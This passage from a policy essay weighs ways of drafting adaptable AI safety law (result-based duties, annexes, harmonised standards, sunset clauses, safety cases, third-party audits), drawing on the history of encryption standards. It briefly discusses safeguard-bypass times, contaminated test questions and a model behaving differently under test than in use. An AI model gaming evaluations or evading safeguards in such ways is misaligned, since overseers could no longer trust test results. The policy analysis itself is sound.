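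Schuett and colleagues want regulators to watch closely how developers apply the principles, possibly from permanent desks in the developers' offices, and to hire experts urgently. They expect the principles to become rules as good practice emerges. By contrast, the American nuclear regulator began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had imposed a heavy burden without preventing major accidents.

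Schuett and colleagues list several assumptions on which the proposal depends. One is that regulators are better at judging a company's method than at designing one. The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard supports this, since NIST chose an excellent cipher that it could not easily have designed itself. But evaluation can be slow, as it was under the Orange Book, when judging a single product could take years. Another assumption is that developers' interests differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues admit that the implication of this is unclear. A company that would twist a principle might also exploit the loopholes in a rule.

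A related principle, technology neutrality, holds that a law should not name or favour a particular technology. The European Union adopted it for telecommunications in 2002 so that the same rules would cover competing kinds of network. The European Commission followed it again in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which mostly regulated uses of AI, such as marking exams or screening migrants, regardless of the technique. When ChatGPT appeared, the proposal largely did not cover the kind of general-purpose model behind it, because such a model has no single use. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed special rules for these models, arguing that the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology. Lawmakers added the rules anyway, and without them the Act would probably have needed replacing before it took effect.

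Neutral wording can also leave hard decisions to bodies that voters have little influence over. If a law requires "appropriate" accuracy, a standards committee or a court has to decide what that means. Neutral wording can also be hard to apply to new technology. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but Dickinson and Frazier (2025) point out in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that courts have struggled to apply it to works made with AI. For the red-teaming duty, it makes sense to specify the harm and leave the testing method open.

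### Eight devices against the historical cases

| Device | Case it would have helped | Case it would not have helped | Use in AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result-based duty | Korean banking software | DES in 1977 | Benefit and risk test in the FRONTIER Act bill |
| "State of the art" clause | DES in the 1990s | Password composition rules before 2010 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
| Delegated annex | Prescription rules that name FIPS 140-2 | The 40-bit export limit | AI Act's compute threshold and list of high-risk uses |
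| Harmonised standard | Korean banks' private encryption protocols | Export ciphers in TLS | AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
| Expiry or review date | Utilities' compulsory password changes | DES, which officials renewed four times | Reviews in the AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill |
| "Or equivalent" route | Password hashing in US agencies | Dual EC | Article 55, for companies that do not use the EU code |
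| Right to patch first | FIPS 140 | Password rules | None yet |
| Ban on known-bad practice | Export ciphers after 2000 | DES in 1977 | AI Act bans some uses of AI, but no weak safety methods |

None of these devices would have saved the higher classes of the Orange Book, because few customers wanted what those classes delivered.

### Result-based duties and "state of the art" clauses

A duty not to let customers lose money to fraud would have left South Korean banks free to drop software that did not prevent fraud. A duty that specifies a result also suits organisations whose circumstances differ. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals for research. Requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, where controlling access to the building protects the chemicals better.

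The same freedom would have done little for buyers of encryption in 1977, since few could have told a strong cipher from a weak one. It also costs more to use, and small American health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that privacy law required. This matters less for frontier AI, where the developers are few and rich.

The serious objection to the example duty is that it would be hard to enforce. It depends on the phrase "substantial help", which a lawyer would attack first. The drafter could choose a result that is easier to measure, such as requiring that experts need at least 20 hours to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has already measured such times for real models. But a developer could then concentrate on delaying those particular experts, and the 20-hour minimum would become outdated, as the 128-bit encryption minimum in Massachusetts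 law has. Because a measurable result partly prescribes a method, it should go in rules that a regulator can change.

The requirements of a "state of the art" clause change without an amendment. Such a clause would have helped federal agencies in the 1990s, when stronger ciphers than DES existed but the standard did not approve them. It works badly when experts are wrong. Before 2010 most of them accepted password composition rules, so a website that dropped those rules would have looked negligent.

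In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi describes a field that had hardly any state of the art to refer to. In the 1970s and 1980s, NIST tried to standardise how programmers develop software. It issued detailed guidance on documentation in 1976 and found six years later that many users had not heard of it. A 1983 standard recommended writing a complete testing plan before any code. Projects that planned everything first tended to run late and over budget, and commercial vendors who ignored the government's standards outcompeted them on cost and quality. NIST conceded that no single technique could guarantee "correct, error-free software".

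Choi regards encryption as the exception. A cipher performs one mathematical function, so experts can compare candidates and agree on the best one. Red-teaming is more like testing software in general, because a tester never knows how many failures remain. This suggests that "state of the art" will be harder to define in Article 55 than it would be in a law on ciphers.

NIST's modern frameworks for cybersecurity and AI avoid locking in weak techniques by prescribing no particular conduct. A company studies its own risks, chooses its own precautions and writes them down. Choi argues that almost any company can therefore claim to follow the frameworks, and that a court cannot use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A legislature that rewards compliance with such a framework, as Ohio's did, may mostly be rewarding companies for producing documents. Someone still has to publish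 a list of methods that are currently good enough, which is the purpose of an annex.

### Annexes and harmonised standards

An annex would have helped with the American rules on electronic prescriptions, which still named FIPS 140-2 in 2026 because the agency had not amended the text. It would not have raised the 40-bit export limit, because the State Department could already change that limit in a newsletter and chose not to.

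Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. It can also add uses to the annex that lists high-risk AI, but only within the eight areas the annex already covers. It cannot add to the list of banned practices this way. That division is sensible, because a ban limits what people may do, and elected representatives should vote on it. In the red-teaming example, the legislature should likewise decide which harm a model must not help to cause, and leave the method of measuring it to the annex. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, similarly recommends regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than a statute.

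The EU also uses harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. It may use another method, but it has to show that the method is adequate. An international standard would have helped South Korean customers, whose banks used unpublished encryption protocols when TLS was available. Such a standard would not have kept export ciphers out of TLS, because the standards body itself included them in the protocol.

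One weakness of this approach is delay. The Commission asked for the standards on high-risk AI by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the date. This was a main reason for postponing the rules that the standards were supposed to support. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the obligations stay the same, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028, four years after it was published.

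NIST's experience suggests that the delay is normal. In its first decade of writing computer standards, NIST estimated that a new one took three years if its own staff wrote it and five if they worked with an industry group. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation an AI model needs to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about 23 in three years and about 180 in five. A standard that names a particular red-teaming test could therefore be out of date by the time it is published. A safer standard would specify how to show that a test works and leave the tests themselves to a list that is updated more often.

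Industry may also write the rules to suit itself. Companies can pay staff to sit on committees for years, which few charities or universities can afford. Government auditors found that the electric utilities' security standards, which an industry body writes, did not fully cover the practices NIST recommended. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work.

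Government involvement doesn't guarantee that a standard is secure either, as the NSA's part in Dual EC showed. NIST's open contests are a better model because they give outsiders a reason to attack each proposal before anyone adopts it. A regulator could publish candidate red-teaming tests in the same way and pay people to build dangerous models that pass them. But it would have to keep some of the test questions secret, because a model can learn any question that appears in its training data.

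### Expiry dates, reviews and delayed starts

Dickinson and Frazier recommend three timing devices to legislators who insist on regulating AI. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to produce evidence that it works. A sunrise clause delays a rule until a condition is met, such as the regulator having enough experts. A retrospective review requires someone to check whether the rule reduced the harm, using measures that the statute sets in advance.

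A sunset clause might have ended compulsory password changes at electric utilities, because by the 2020s hardly any password researchers would have argued for renewing the requirement. But a review often achieves little, as the renewals of DES showed, unless work on the next method begins before the current one expires.

Only the method should have an expiry date. Congress authorised the chemical plant programme for a limited period, and that authority ran out in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce any of the 18 standards. In the red-teaming example, the drafter should therefore let each test in the annex expire, perhaps after 18 months, but keep the prohibition in force. If no new test is ready, developers would have to justify their own methods one by one. That extra work would give them a reason to help develop the next test.

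AI laws mostly require reviews but set no expiry dates. The Commission must consider every year whether to amend the AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and California's technology department has a similar duty. Neither duty guarantees a change. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act included a sunrise clause. The high-risk rules would have started once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were not. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, and slow committee work cannot delay it.

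### Equivalent methods and safety cases

The payment card industry's security standard lets a company that has trouble meeting a requirement use another method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective. A federal agency with that right could have protected passwords with Argon2 years ago. The electric utilities' exception for old equipment is narrower, since it does not let an engineer use a different method just because it is better. The card industry's rule would not have helped with Dual EC, because the problem was a bad method on the approved list, and companies already had three other generators to choose from.

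Proving equivalence is harder for an AI model than for a hashing scheme. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the example duty, a developer might argue as follows:

1. Tests with biologists show which steps in making a weapon the model could help with.
2. The safeguards block requests about those steps, and expert attackers need at least seven hours to get past them.
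3. The company's monitoring detects such attempts and closes the account within one hour.
4. An untrained person will therefore almost never get the help.

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. A regulator can ask what happens if the attacker opens a new account every 50 minutes, or copies a working method from someone who has already spent the seven hours. The developer must then provide evidence on both points or add a safeguard. The regulator would not have found either problem from a pass mark on 500 questions.

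Schuett and colleagues suggest requiring a safety case before each release of a new frontier system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that, unlike most older certificates, every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Step 2, for example, assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. If researchers showed that it did not, the finding would lapse without anyone amending the annex.

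Regulators may not be able to judge such arguments, and the evidence from other fields is discouraging. The office that enforces American health privacy rules oversees more than a million organisations. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, falling to 60 people at one point, while reported breaches rose. FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses still got their certificates. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but each case would be much harder to judge.

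Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do much of the work, choosing their own methods and seeing confidential information. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. The second relies less on what the company says about itself, and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

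This would relieve the shortage of skilled officials but bring back the conflict of interest that arises when the vendor pays the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also acknowledge that auditing could decline into a "checkbox exercise". Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain from compulsory audits. For now, a regulator that accepts a safety case has to take some of the company's evidence on trust.

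### Patching first and banning bad practice

An express right to patch before retesting would have removed the worst feature of FIPS 140, and FedRAMP's policy now comes close to granting one. It would not have helped with the password rules, because the requirement itself was the flaw. In an AI safety law, this right would mean that if a developer learned that a certain phrase defeats the safeguards, it could block the phrase the same day and repeat the tests afterwards. Retesting would still matter, because a small repair can do great damage, as the Debian programmer's did. The law could require the developer to report the change within a week and finish retesting within two months.

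No current AI law needs this clause, because none of them certifies models. It would be needed if the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act bill began approving exact versions of a model one at a time. Brundage and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement of thorough periodic audits, extra reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

Bans on known-bad practices are the easiest of these methods to enforce. After January 2000, a rule against export ciphers on web servers would have prevented FREAK, and the US government's 2017 directive showed that such an order can work. A ban is useless when no replacement is available, as was the case for most DES users in 1977. Choi cites a proposal by Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky to make software developers automatically liable for defined worst practices. Their proposal avoids the need to decide what good practice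 is, which NIST never managed to do for software.

In the red-teaming duty, such a clause might read: "A developer may not rely on test questions that it knows were in the model's training data." This would have covered the year-two scandal, because a developer that knew of the researchers' discovery could no longer have lawfully relied on the test. Such bans also seldom become outdated, since a bad safety method rarely becomes good later. But they cover only known failures, so they can support a result-based duty but not replace it.

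### Flexibility in the wrong hands

A regulator that can replace a required test with a stronger one can also choose a weaker one. It might do so because a new government wants to please developers, or because a developer threatens to leave. OpenAI has already reserved a similar freedom in its own framework.

One response is to let officials change a rule in one direction only, as the FRONTIER Act bill does with its compute threshold. Allowing only stricter rules, as a drafter who cared most about safety would, can keep a weak technique in place, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a change makes people safer. Requiring password changes every 90 days looked stricter than requiring none, so under such a law officials could not have dropped the requirement.

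It is better to set different procedures for suspending a test and for adding one or accepting more risk. In the example, the regulator could suspend a test at once on published evidence that it fails, but the suspension would end after six months unless the regulator confirmed it. To add a test or accept a higher level of risk, the regulator would have to publish its evidence, invite comments and explain how the new version achieves the result the statute requires. A court could then check whether it had done so. These procedures would make it difficult to weaken the rules quietly, though a determined government could still ask the legislature to repeal the law.

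### The case for waiting

Dickinson and Frazier would prefer that legislators mostly leave AI alone for now. They argue that statutes are hard to change because companies build their business around them and a compliance industry comes to depend on them. A rule in one large market can also spread to others. California's fire-safety rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and it put flame-retardant chemicals in American homes before people understood the health risks. Dickinson and Frazier regard compute thresholds as an early example of the same mistake in AI. They think adaptive statutes would be better, but doubt that American legislators will write them, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

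In the meantime they would rely on the common law, in which judges apply general standards such as reasonable care to each new dispute. If a chatbot defames someone or an autonomous machine injures a bystander, a court can ask whether the company designed it defectively or failed to warn people. Courts don't need a list of approved methods to do this, and lawsuits reveal facts about failures that no legislature could have predicted.

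The historical cases support much of this argument, especially about stickiness, but they give less support to waiting. Most popular websites went without encryption for two decades even though no rule prevented them from using it. Courts can also be slow to question a certificate, and banks have used certification as evidence against their own customers. If Choi is right that programmers agree on no single standard of reasonable care, judges will have as much trouble finding one as NIST did. Most importantly, courts act after the harm. That may be acceptable for defamation, but a company whose model helped someone start an epidemic could not pay for the damage.

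Winter and Bullock take a position in between. They too want to avoid heavy regulation for now, but they argue that a government needs years to build the capacity to regulate well and so cannot wait until the risks are obvious. They would start with reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and the ability to test models before release, and they expect the cost to fall mostly on taxpayers. Their proposal would give the government the staff that an annex needs. Dickinson and Frazier also say that lawmakers should develop real expertise before they add duties, because audits that nobody in government can evaluate only look like oversight. The two pairs disagree about how soon governments will need to regulate, but both would want the regulator to hire its experts before anyone drafts the list of 500 questions.
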